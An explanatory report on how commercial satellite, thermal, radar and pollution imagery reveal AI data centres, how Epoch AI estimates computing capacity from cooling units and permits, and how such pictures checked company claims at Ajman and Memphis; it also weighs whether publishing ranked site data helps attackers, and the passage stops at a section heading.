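# Public satellite imaging of AI data centres and its security implications

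## What satellites show of a data centre and who controls the pictures

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. The largest class, at 50 to 100 megawatts of electric power or more, often covers tens to hundreds of football fields, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Sites that large are hard to hide from above, and anyone, not only governments, can now buy a satellite picture sharp enough to show each fan on the roof.

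An inspector can use a satellite picture of a data centre to check whether a company or a state has built what it declared, but an attacker can use the same picture to find the building, and a later one to see whether the attack worked. The policy question is how much public pictures help each of them, and what a government or a company achieves by withholding the pictures. The answer depends on cameras, orbits and prices.

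### Resolution, revisit time and tasking

Ground resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. At 10 m, an analyst can make out buildings and cleared land. The Federation's study sets 50 cm as the coarsest resolution that will do for recognising a data centre's equipment, and at about 30 cm an analyst can count individual cooling fans. Sellers round these figures down. Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, sells pictures from its newest satellites as "30 cm class", while the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, a university guide, gives 34 cm for a view straight down. The "15 cm" pictures on several price lists come from the same 30 cm cameras and are sharpened with software.

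Revisit time is how long it takes before a satellite or fleet can photograph the same place again. Vantor advertises up to 15 passes a day over one spot with its ten satellites, and delivery in as little as 15 minutes. Its competitor Planet Labs has about 200 satellites that photograph much of the Earth every day, but in less detail. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that all commercial satellites together could photograph every place on the planet every few hours, as Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reported in June 2026. Cloud cover and other customers' orders can keep the fleets from reaching these figures.

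A buyer who wants a picture from a particular day can look for one in a catalogue of archive pictures, which may not have it, or order a satellite to take a new one. Ordering a new picture, called tasking, costs more and depends on the weather and the satellite's next pass. An archive picture is often good enough for a building that stays in place for decades, and it can even show more than a new one. According to the Federation's study, pictures taken during construction, before the roof goes on, may show how the rows of computer racks will run.

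### Optical, thermal and radar sensors

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, much as a camera does. Their pictures are the sharpest that most people can read without training, and make up most of the market. The satellites cannot photograph a site at night or through cloud, and once a building has a roof, their pictures show only its outside. A finished data centre looks much the same whether its chips are running at full load or have not yet arrived.

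Thermal sensors record heat, so they come closer than optical ones to showing whether a data centre is running. The British company SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Texas at 3.5 m resolution. Some of the cooling and electrical equipment glows and some is dark, which lets a viewer tell the working parts of the site from the idle ones. This account comes from the company selling the images and covers only one image, and a bitcoin mine is not an AI data centre, though it is also a large hall of hot chips. The data company SynMax flew a drone over a 50-megawatt hall with a reported start date of October 2025 and found cooling units installed across the roof, all of them cold. An optical image would have suggested that the hall was finished and working. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a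 working data centre may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run continuously. Satellites provide few such thermal images, and SatVu launched only its second satellite in March 2026.

Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud and smoke. The American operator Umbra offers free sample images with a resolution as fine as 16 cm, and the European Space Agency counts 82 radar satellites launched for the Finnish company ICEYE alone. The Space Review's *Seeing through the storm* includes an optical and a radar image of a chip factory under construction in Ohio. Cloud covers part of the optical image, while the radar image shows the structure and its metal foundations. Radar doesn't record colour or heat, and interpreting the images takes practice. The Federation of American Scientists lists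 the use of radar on data centres as a subject for further research, so for now the evidence for its value there comes from other building sites.

A fourth kind of instrument can show that a data centre is operating, even at low resolution. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA sensor that measures air pollution over the United States every hour, in pixels of 2 by 4.5 km. They took two weeks of readings at a time, rotated each cloud-free scene so that the wind always blew in the same direction, and subtracted the pollution pattern of the preceding months. This left the plume of the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, the data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis. The plume first appeared in December 2025, at roughly 530 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, and had more than doubled by August 2026. Emissions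 lagged behind the number of turbines on site, which suggests that some turbines stood idle. A photograph could hardly have established this. However, the method works only when emissions are high. If the turbines had met the limits in the site's permit, about 47 kg an hour in total, the plume would have been too faint to detect, and a data centre that runs on grid power gives off no such plume.

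### What gives a data centre away

Data centres are large and flat-roofed, like many warehouses and factories. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maps AI data centres, explains in its *Methodology* that three features together distinguish a data centre: cooling units with fans, on the roof or around the building; rows of backup generators, usually diesel; and a substation, where power comes in from the grid. The cooling units matter most for measurement. A data centre has to get rid of nearly all the electricity it uses as heat, so the number and size of its cooling units are related to the power available to the computers inside. Epoch AI uses this relation to estimate computing capacity.

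There are exceptions. Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. In China and in hot countries, the substation may be inside its own building. Equipment next to a hall may belong to a neighbour. The Federation's study therefore considers optical pictures poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Epoch AI's experience only partly supports this. Its staff had read that Amazon was building somewhere in one Mississippi county, which made it feasible to search free pictures for freshly cleared land. They then zoomed in and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

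Small data centres are also harder to identify from satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit near 10 megawatts, enough to run computing capacity equal to about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A site of that size needs a cooling plant that looks unusually large for the building. A 1-megawatt site can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and hotels, and a 100-kilowatt site fits into a 12-metre container. The supporting test is limited, since it rests on one researcher's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. The paper notes that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that an owner who tries to hide a larger one might succeed.

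Satellite images cannot show, at any resolution, the type of chip in a data centre, who owns it or what it is computing. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company uses a given site, because AI developers rent capacity under secret contracts. Scher and Thiergart doubt that optical satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. A hot roof shows that chips are consuming power, but not whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or mining bitcoin.

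### Who sells the pictures, and for how much

The free pictures come from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, part of its Copernicus programme. They have a resolution of 10 m, and Epoch AI uses them to date land clearing and new buildings. Sharper pictures cost money, though less than many people expect. The table gives January 2026 prices from an American reseller, LandInfo (2026), for pictures from Vantor, Airbus and the South Korean KOMPSAT-3A. For Planet's SkySat and the Chinese Jilin-1, it gives typical prices from Bellingcat's *Apollo Mapping*, a guide for investigators who work from open sources.

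| Satellites | Resolution | Archive, per km² | New picture, per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 (EU) | 10 m | free | no tasking |
| Vantor WorldView (US) | 30 cm | $25.50 | $32.50 |
| Airbus Pléiades Neo (Europe) | 30 cm | $22.50 | $32.50 |
| KOMPSAT-3A (South Korea) | 40 cm | $8 | $18 |
| Planet SkySat (US) | 50 cm | about $6.50 | not listed |
| Jilin-1 (China) | 70 cm | about $6 | not listed |

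The minimum order matters more than the rate. LandInfo sets a minimum of 100 km² for a new Airbus picture, so one at 30 cm costs at least $3,250, and it adds 80 per cent to the price of new 30 cm Vantor pictures in some high-demand regions. Such prices explain why the Federation's study calls recent sharp imagery "often prohibitively expensive". Other resellers' prices have since weakened that judgement. SkyWatch's *Pricing* lists pictures of 30 to 49 cm from $19 per km² for archive images and $29 for new ones, with a minimum order of 1 km². At those starting rates, a new picture of a 4 km² campus costs $116, and weekly pictures for a year cost about $6,000. A volunteer group could afford to watch a handful of sites weekly, but watching a thousand would cost about $6 million a year, which is too much for volunteers and trivial for a government. Radar costs more. SkyFi's *Pricing August 2025*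 (2025) lists an existing ICEYE scene at $450 and a new one at 50 cm from $2,200.

Western buyers can get Chinese satellite images through the same resellers. The American reseller Apollo Mapping (2025) added SuperView Neo-3, a Chinese satellite with 50 cm resolution, to its list in May 2025. Such lists show the resolutions that foreign customers can readily buy, and Chinese operators may well have sharper images. Because the sellers are based in different countries, a US government order binds only some of them, which makes the supply harder to control.

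The supply is also growing. Planet's newer Pelican satellites take 50 cm pictures, and Planet Labs announced in *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) that it would start producing a 30 cm class in autumn 2026, in a Berlin factory that can scale up to 60 satellites a year. Vantor (2026) plans 20 cm class satellites, for 2029 according to its website. The number of satellites may therefore rise fast, although sharpness is improving slowly.

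### Public, restricted and classified imagery

Public imagery is imagery that anyone can download or buy. Restricted imagery comes from the same commercial satellites, but their operators delay it, lower its resolution or sell it only to approved customers. Classified imagery comes from government reconnaissance satellites. The United States has flown these since the late 1950s and normally keeps their pictures secret.

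Governments can suddenly restrict access to commercial pictures through the licences their satellite companies need. Companies can also do so by their own decision, as Planet did in 2026 when it began to hold back pictures of parts of the Middle East for 14 days. *Commercial Space Remote Sensing and Its Role in National Security*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a government could also buy half of a fleet's daily capacity and keep for itself every picture taken in its share. The brief also discusses a draft contract of July 2021 from the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs America's spy satellites. One clause, once activated, would have required a company to permanently withhold all its pictures of a designated area from everyone the government had not approved. CSIS objected that foreign firms would go on selling pictures of the same area, so the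 clause would mainly hurt the companies that signed it.

### What an attacker and a verifier want from a picture

An attacker might use satellite pictures to choose a target, locate it or judge damage. In each case, the added risk depends on what the pictures let the attacker do that other available sources would not. Choosing among data centres requires knowing which ones matter, and company announcements and news reports often reveal this. Locating a building takes one picture of any age, or none. When Epoch AI can't find a data centre by searching satellite pictures, it often finds a more precise address in a building permit. Judging damage requires a new picture soon after the event, because archived pictures can't show the damage and witnesses may be few or unreliable. The day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, Planet e-mailed journalists a link to pictures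 of the bases that the strikes had hit. Armed forces pay for both speed and sharpness. Vantor's chief executive, Dan Smoot, told Via Satellite (2026) that customers in the wars in Ukraine and Iran had learned that frequent pictures are not enough if they are unclear, though he has a commercial interest in saying so because Vantor sells pictures that are both frequent and clear.

A verifier, meaning anyone who checks whether a party does what it has declared or promised, wants to find sites, measure them and watch them change. Finding an undeclared site, one that a party should have reported but did not, is the hardest of these tasks, because the verifier has to search a whole country, while an attacker needs only a single address. The verifier can search with cheap pictures that cover wide areas, then check candidate sites with sharper ones. Measuring a site takes pictures of its cooling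 units at 30 cm resolution, but they need not be recent. Watching a site change takes a regular series of pictures, and even free ones at 10 m resolution show the ground being cleared and the roofs going on. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months to build, so a verifier who follows construction can usually wait two weeks for a picture, but an attacker who wants to know whether to strike again cannot.

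## Epoch AI's estimates of computing capacity from public images

Epoch AI put a free public database of large AI data centres online on 4 November 2025, announcing it in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The database began with 13 American sites, which together held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers worldwide. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.) By late 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, which is the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. Each site has a timeline of estimated power, computing capacity and cost.

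Epoch AI publishes its formulas, main sources and many of its corrections, so outsiders can follow an estimate from an image of a building's roof to the number of chips inside. They can also see which steps rely on images and which rely on permits, press releases or guesses.

### Finding a site and collecting the evidence

Epoch AI finds most sites for its database through company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media and its own earlier list of chip clusters. It finds some by accident in images. While studying Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, for example, staff came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest data centres, sets a lower threshold outside the United States, and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. It includes a planned site only once construction has begun and staff think the company has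 a good chance of finishing it.

The staff then look for images. They buy most of the sharp ones through the reseller SkyWatch, some from the archive and some taken to order. The close-ups that Epoch AI uses to illustrate fan counts at Omaha and Abilene, the two examples below, come from Vexcel, which photographs from aircraft. Drone video and thermal images sometimes help show whether a building is running and what kind of cooling it has.

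Permits are the third source. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run. The application gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often size the generators to carry the whole site at its peak, but some don't, so Epoch AI's staff check the figure against other evidence. An application may also state how many buildings the company plans and who owns the facility, which an image taken before construction can't show. However, permits record plans, which companies may later change.

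### From fans to megawatts

The cooling model converts what an analyst sees on a roof into electric power. To build it, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted statistical relations between a unit's cooling capacity and its visible features: the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The analyst identifies the type first. At Abilene, for example, the rectangular units have 24 fans each, which marks them as air-cooled chillers. Two formulas then give the building's power:

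IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights, which makes the cooling capacity somewhat larger than the IT power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the total power a data centre consumes to the power its computers consume. Epoch AI uses the peak value, which compares capacities rather than average consumption. Without better information, it assumes 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

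One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and each fan is 5.5 m across. From the image, the model estimates that the seven towers have 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, or about 15 MW per fan. This can be checked against a permit document, which lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry counts 3 gallons a minute as one cooling-tower ton, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW. The model's estimate is 0.6 per cent lower.

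That is a very close match, but it confirms only the step from fans to cooling capacity. With a cooling overhead of 1 to 1.2, towers of this size could serve 175 to 210 MW of computers. Epoch AI's current entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 MW of IT power per building and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest days of the year. If 79 MW is right, an analyst relying only on the fans would have overestimated the building's IT power by a factor of two or more.

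### From megawatts to chips

Since no picture shows the chips, the staff infer them from the owner and the date. They estimate which companies buy which chips, and assume that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. A Google building that opens in early 2026 therefore gets a mix of two generations of Google's own TPU chips, and a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025 gets Nvidia's B200. Two more formulas follow:

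Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = chip quantity × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Chip power is the manufacturer's rating for one chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The IT overhead accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 B200 chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74. The last number in the second formula is the H100's peak speed in operations per second using 8-bit numbers, the format that most of the largest training runs use.

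Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight buildings in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's staff had six estimates of the total power of one building, some from reported figures and some from the cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the staff chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. They divided this by a peak PUE of 1.4 to get 105 MW of IT power.

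The next step is to work out how much power each chip requires. In technical notes on a Microsoft site that uses the same racks, Lockwood gives a rating of 140 kW per rack, or 1.94 kW for each of the 72 chips. This rating already includes server overhead, so only the factor of 1.14 still has to be applied, which gives 2.22 kW per chip. The building can therefore support about 47,400 chips. The figures in Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, imply that each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100. The table compares the result with the published figures.

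| Stargate Abilene | Worked from 147 MW | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total facility power, one building | 147 MW | 144 MW |
| IT power, one building | 105 MW | 103 MW |
| IT power per chip | 2.22 kW | 2.04 kW |
| Chips, one building | 47,400 | 50,400 |
| H100-equivalents, one building | 120,000 | 127,000 |
| H100-equivalents, eight buildings | 958,000 | 1,019,000 |

The two totals are 6 per cent apart. Most of the gap comes from the power per chip. Dividing the published 2.04 kW by 1.74 leaves about 1,175 watts for the chip itself, somewhat less than the rack rating implies. The totals agree well, but this is weak evidence of how well capacity can be estimated from images, because the figure of 103 MW per building came from the site's developer, Crusoe. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site's entry in the database, gives Crusoe as the source.

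The assumed chip type can change the estimate of computing capacity far more than a miscounted fan. Each of the Omaha buildings has 79 MW, but the first, which opened in 2024, counts as 40,000 H100-equivalents, the third, from 2026, as 111,000, and the fifth, which the staff expect in 2028, as 401,000. The staff also revise their assumptions later. An earlier version of the Omaha timeline in Epoch AI's satellite viewer gave the site 108,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, and the present one gives it 88,000 at the same power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, contains a bigger correction. On 6 November 2026 the estimate for Huawei's site at Wuhu in China fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents after the staff replaced a single assumed chip type with a mix of four. The estimate of the site's IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

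### How wrong the estimates can be

According to its own analysis, Epoch AI estimates a site's IT power to within a factor of 1.4 in 80 per cent of cases. If it estimates 100 MW, there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between about 71 and 140 MW. The range used to be slightly wider. In January 2026, *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, an article on the Polish technology site PurePC, reported it as 66 to 150 per cent of the estimate.

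The cooling model alone is less certain in theory, because manufacturers' specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be anywhere between half and twice the prediction, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. In practice the model has been more accurate. It was nearly exact in the two cases where the staff obtained the true cooling capacity, and its other predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips. Those percentages probably overstate its accuracy, since the staff tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. They also cover only power, so an estimate in H100-equivalents has the added uncertainty about the chips.

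Epoch AI's staff initially took the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, like those at Omaha. Their model returned 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat per fan. Tom's Hardware reported that Microsoft's design uses 172 fans, each 20 feet (6 m) across. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now lists the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 2 MW per fan if all 172 serve that building, while a slightly smaller fan at Omaha corresponds to 15 MW of cooling. Both types look like rows of large round fans from above, so an analyst who counts the fans correctly but mistakes one type for the other can still get the power wrong several times over.

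Other Fairwater estimates have also changed substantially. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put each building at around a gigawatt and the site at 3.3 GW by late 2027, with a warning that these figures were more speculative than others in the database. The current projection is 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. The two totals are hard to compare because the older one includes cooling and Microsoft has since changed its plan from four buildings to eleven. The first building is easier to compare, and its 369 MW comes to roughly 440 to 520 MW with cooling, about half the 2025 estimate.

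Epoch AI's cooling model does not work for Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans outside, so staff have to estimate the halls' power from other evidence. This is a considerable gap because Amazon owns the largest site in the database by IT power, the 1,037 MW campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI expects Amazon's hall design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

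A building's purpose can be as hard to identify from images as its cooling. In April 2026, Epoch AI lowered its projected capacity for Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog*, after an industry expert told the staff that they had misidentified several buildings, including a large tent that was not for AI.

The user of the chips is often unknown as well. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites and marks each name as confident, likely or speculative. To learn more about who uses the chips, it has started a separate estimate of how much computing five leading AI developers use, based on its own site data, power figures the developers have disclosed, financial filings and outside analysts' estimates. Even when the user is known, the company can split one data centre among many jobs. For someone checking a limit on training runs, for example,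 the building's capacity is only an upper bound on the computing power a run uses there.

### How much comes from documents and company statements

Epoch AI used both images and other sources to date the buildings in its Abilene timeline. It judged the first building operational in late September 2025 because Crusoe had announced that the first phase was live and an image showed finished equipment and neatly parked cars. It took the second building's date from a state filing, and images from before and after that date are consistent with it.

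In March 2026 the next two buildings looked complete from above, and the staff expected them to be running by 1 April, although fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. On 22 April Oracle posted that only 200 MW, the capacity of two buildings, was in operation, so the staff moved their estimate to late May. By late July all the remaining buildings had roofs, but outsiders could not tell whether they were in use. In September an Oracle executive said on an earnings call that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW.

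Oracle gave no opening dates for the last two buildings, so Epoch AI's staff relied on images. The eighth building looked roughly the same in March as the third had the previous September. The staff assumed that the third had opened seven months after the September image, so they added seven months to March and estimated early November for the eighth. (The same database entry now dates the third building's opening to late May, which would make the gap eight months and the estimate late November.) Three quarters of the 824 MW that the database gives for Abilene is therefore based on a company's statements, and one quarter is extrapolated from how a building looked in spring. The extrapolations tend to be optimistic. In November 2025 the staff expected the campus to pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026, and they now estimate that it did so about four months later.

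Most of the dates for Omaha come from images. Epoch AI's staff considered the first building operational six months after its roof was complete, and the second after eight months, once the cooling towers looked finished. The timeline includes no company statements, and none corrected it, so errors are less likely to come to light at Omaha than at the better-documented site.

The database lists the kinds of evidence behind each timeline, and they vary widely. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which covers a sister site of the one in Wisconsin, lists drone pictures and a disclosed chip type among its evidence. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a campus in Inner Mongolia, lists no regulatory filings. The timelines for all five sites in the table also rely on satellite pictures.

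| Site | Cooling model | Drone pictures | Company disclosures | Regulatory filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google Omaha | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fairwater Atlanta | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Huawei Horinger | yes | no | yes | no |

None of the five relies on images alone. The number of chips is rarely public, though. According to *Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis of the same data, SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites are among the few for which a company has disclosed chip types and counts.

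Horinger is the closest case to an inspection with little cooperation from the other side. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) follows the site's growth in satellite pictures, including the demolition of villages to make room for it. Its evidence that much of the campus is for AI comes from Huawei documents describing servers built for training and running large models. The database lists the site at 170 MW. By its figures, Horinger has about 18 per cent of the IT power of SpaceXAI's largest site in Memphis but only 7 per cent of the computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. An inspector with only the pictures would have to guess how large that difference is.

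### What the database leaves out

On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. At launch the figure was about 15 per cent, and in September 2026 it was 44 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI makes the estimate by comparing the capacity at the listed sites with a worldwide total derived from chip sales data. This comparison gives a rough figure for the capacity missing from the database, but the sales data cannot be used to locate it.

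Probably more than half of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the database, and even at the favourable end of the interval a fifth is. Little of this capacity is necessarily secret. Some of it must be in data centres that opened before 2024, which the staff mostly leave out on purpose. More is in sites under 100 MW, which Epoch AI describes as harder to find and significant in total. China is a larger gap. When the database had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation that uses the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building.

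For verification, the width of the interval around the coverage estimate matters more than its midpoint. The interval spans 49 percentage points, whereas the 1.02 million H100-equivalents at Abilene would have been 7 per cent of all the capacity delivered by late 2025 and are a smaller share of today's total. Another site as large as Abilene could therefore be missing from the list without affecting the coverage figure noticeably. Proposals for international agreements on AI have to include other methods of searching for undeclared sites.

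### The case for and against publishing

Epoch AI says it built the database to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher there, similarly said in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have a lot of proprietary data while many other people have none. The licence in Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) lets anyone download, reuse and redistribute the data with credit. It covers the measurements but not the high-resolution images, which belong to the companies that took them.

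Neither the launch announcement nor the methodology discusses whether the data could help somebody attack a data centre. There seems to be no published criticism of the database on those grounds, including in 404 Media's article. This is surprising because the database is public, ranks the world's largest AI sites, gives a street address for 82 of the 96 and often names the AI company that uses the site.

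The addresses in Epoch AI's database probably add little to what is already public, since they come from public records. Google publishes a directory of its own data centres, and the Federation of American Scientists lists several other public directories, including one from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. If Epoch AI deleted the addresses, a reader who knew a site's name and town could usually find its address again in an afternoon.

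The ranking is more useful to an attacker, because no single permit or press release contains it. Without it, somebody who wanted to hit a particular AI company, or the largest site already running, would have to repeat much of the research described above. A government with an intelligence service can do that easily, but a small group would find it harder, so the ranking saves it real work. However, the very largest sites are also the ones their owners advertise.

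The database is close to useless for judging damage after an attack, because that requires a fresh picture. The newest sharp picture in the Abilene entry dates from 27 July 2026 and the newest of Omaha from 13 May, so by early December they were four and nearly seven months old.

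## Checking company claims at Ajman and Memphis

Epoch AI bases three quarters of the capacity it lists for Abilene on company statements. The Federation of American Scientists compared such statements with dated images at two other sites. One is at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the Abu Dhabi company Khazna is building a 100-megawatt data centre. The other is Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) powered up in September 2024 and which is the older neighbour of Colossus 2. The sample is small, and both sites are better documented than most. The trained imagery analyst who wrote the study had also annotated images for Epoch AI, so the Memphis half is not a fully independent check on Epoch AI's method.

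### Steel at Ajman

Khazna announced in mid-October 2024, at a technology fair in Dubai, that the Ajman project would have 20 halls of 5 MW each. *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (Cabral, 2024) reports that Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025. The announcement on the UAE Government's website gives the same date but also puts completion 15 months away, which from October would mean January 2026. The table compares Khazna's statements with what the Federation's analyst saw in satellite images, all free from Google Earth or Copernicus.

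| Date | Khazna's statement | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | | two fenced yards and some temporary storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | | the outline of the site and a dark line across it |
| 15 October 2024 | ground broken; running by third quarter of 2025 | |
| 3 April 2025 | | unfinished foundations, bare ground in the east |
| 21 April 2025 | steel structures complete; first phase due December 2026 | |
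| 28 May 2025 | | pale slabs, probably concrete, over a dark base layer |
| 22 August 2025 | | metal framing nearly done, eastern end still open |
| 13 November 2025 | | roof well advanced |

The October claim holds up, because the dark line showed that work had started. At 10 m resolution it could have been any kind of digging, but a sharper picture from November shows that it was the beginning of a paved road.

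The April claim is harder to defend. In its release, as Mid-East.Info published it, Khazna wrote "With the steel structures now complete". The last picture before the release was taken 18 days earlier and shows a building still missing some of its foundations. The Federation's study relies on that picture, but a fast crew might have finished the steel in 18 days. The August picture is better evidence because the frame still had gaps, so it can't have been complete in April.

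That argument assumes that Khazna meant the frame of the whole building. The study acknowledges that "steel structures" may refer to something else, and the release doesn't define the term. Khazna could have meant one section, or beams that a factory had made but not yet delivered. The pictures can't show which it meant. If the company had written that the steel frames of all 20 halls were standing, anyone with the May picture could have shown that the claim was false. The study's suggestion that the release was "optimistic or strategically timed" is a guess about motive, and the pictures provide no evidence for or against it.

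Comparing the two company announcements would also have shown that Ajman was late. The April release moved the date to December 2026, 15 months after the end of the quarter that Khazna had first named, although "initial project phase" is another undefined term. The pictures gave a reason to believe the new date over the old one. At the usual pace of 18 to 30 months, a site started in October 2024 would open between April 2026 and April 2027. Epoch AI has since cited the delay at Ajman in its forecast for a larger site in the same country. Blackridge Research's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, a market-research page and a weak source, reports no announcement of a start by December 2025 and forecasts partial operation by December 2026.

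Such delays may be common. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* reported that satellite images pointed to possible delays at 40 per cent of AI data centre construction sites, though the companies denied this. The delay at Ajman also matters politically because the United States decided in November 2025 to allow sales of advanced chips to the Emirates, and those chips need a finished hall to run in.

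### Turbines in Memphis

At Memphis, the dispute was over gas turbines, which xAI began to install soon after it announced the site in June 2024. Local residents noticed them first. Most of the dates below come from *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group that fought the company's permits and later sued it. Its characterizations of events therefore deserve less trust than its dates.

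In August 2024 the county health department was asked for any permits for xAI's Memphis site and found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center then had the site photographed from an aeroplane flown by SouthWings, a group that arranges flights for environmental causes, and counted 35 turbines. Together they could generate 422 MW, about as much as a public utility's gas plant in a nearby town, according to the law centre's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*. After the law centre threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the surplus turbines, and on 2 July the department approved 15.

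The Federation's study wrongly says that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, which would make only the other 20 a violation. By the law centre's dates, xAI had no permit at all in April 2025, so either all 35 turbines were unlawful or none were. The health department said none were, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need a permit. The law centre appealed, and in December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot. A month later the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable turbines need permits. The count of 35 stayed the same throughout, but whether the turbines were lawful depended on paperwork that images can't show.

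The study acknowledges that the discovery was made from an aeroplane, but argues that a satellite image could also have revealed it. This is plausible, because the study's author counted 12 turbines in a satellite image taken on 19 October 2025. But someone would have had to order the image, and people living nearby provided the reason to look.

The study takes the 12 turbines as proof that xAI had changed its behaviour. The number at Colossus 1 was within the permit, but a count on one day doesn't measure emissions and covers only one site. In July 2025, an xAI affiliate had bought a former power plant in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. Neighbours there began to complain about noise in November, which was the first public sign that more turbines were running without a permit. Counts at Colossus 1 would still have shown compliance throughout the autumn.

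### How much power

The study uses Epoch AI's cooling model to estimate the capacity of Colossus 1 at roughly 200 to 500 MW, and calls this consistent with the expected 300 MW. But the 300 MW includes only power from the grid. The city's utility said in May 2025 that it was supplying 150 MW and that xAI had asked for 150 MW more. Cleanview counts about 198 MW of generation on the site as well. If everything ran at once, Colossus 1 could draw nearly 500 MW, and the estimated range is too wide to distinguish this from 300 MW.

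The study's other estimate is much tighter. The utility had published the rating of one substation, 150 MW, on an annotated satellite picture. A later picture shows a second substation of about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also deliver about 150 MW. This matches the utility's figure, but it wasn't a blind test, because the utility had stated that figure five months before the satellite took the later picture.

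Even a wide estimate can expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's staff had examined a satellite image and found cooling for about 350 MW. Even if the model was off by a factor of two, its theoretical worst case, the site had cooling for at most 700 MW. By August Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated the site's IT power at 946 MW, so Musk, like Khazna, had described capacity that was coming but not yet in place.

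### Heim and Pilz's objection

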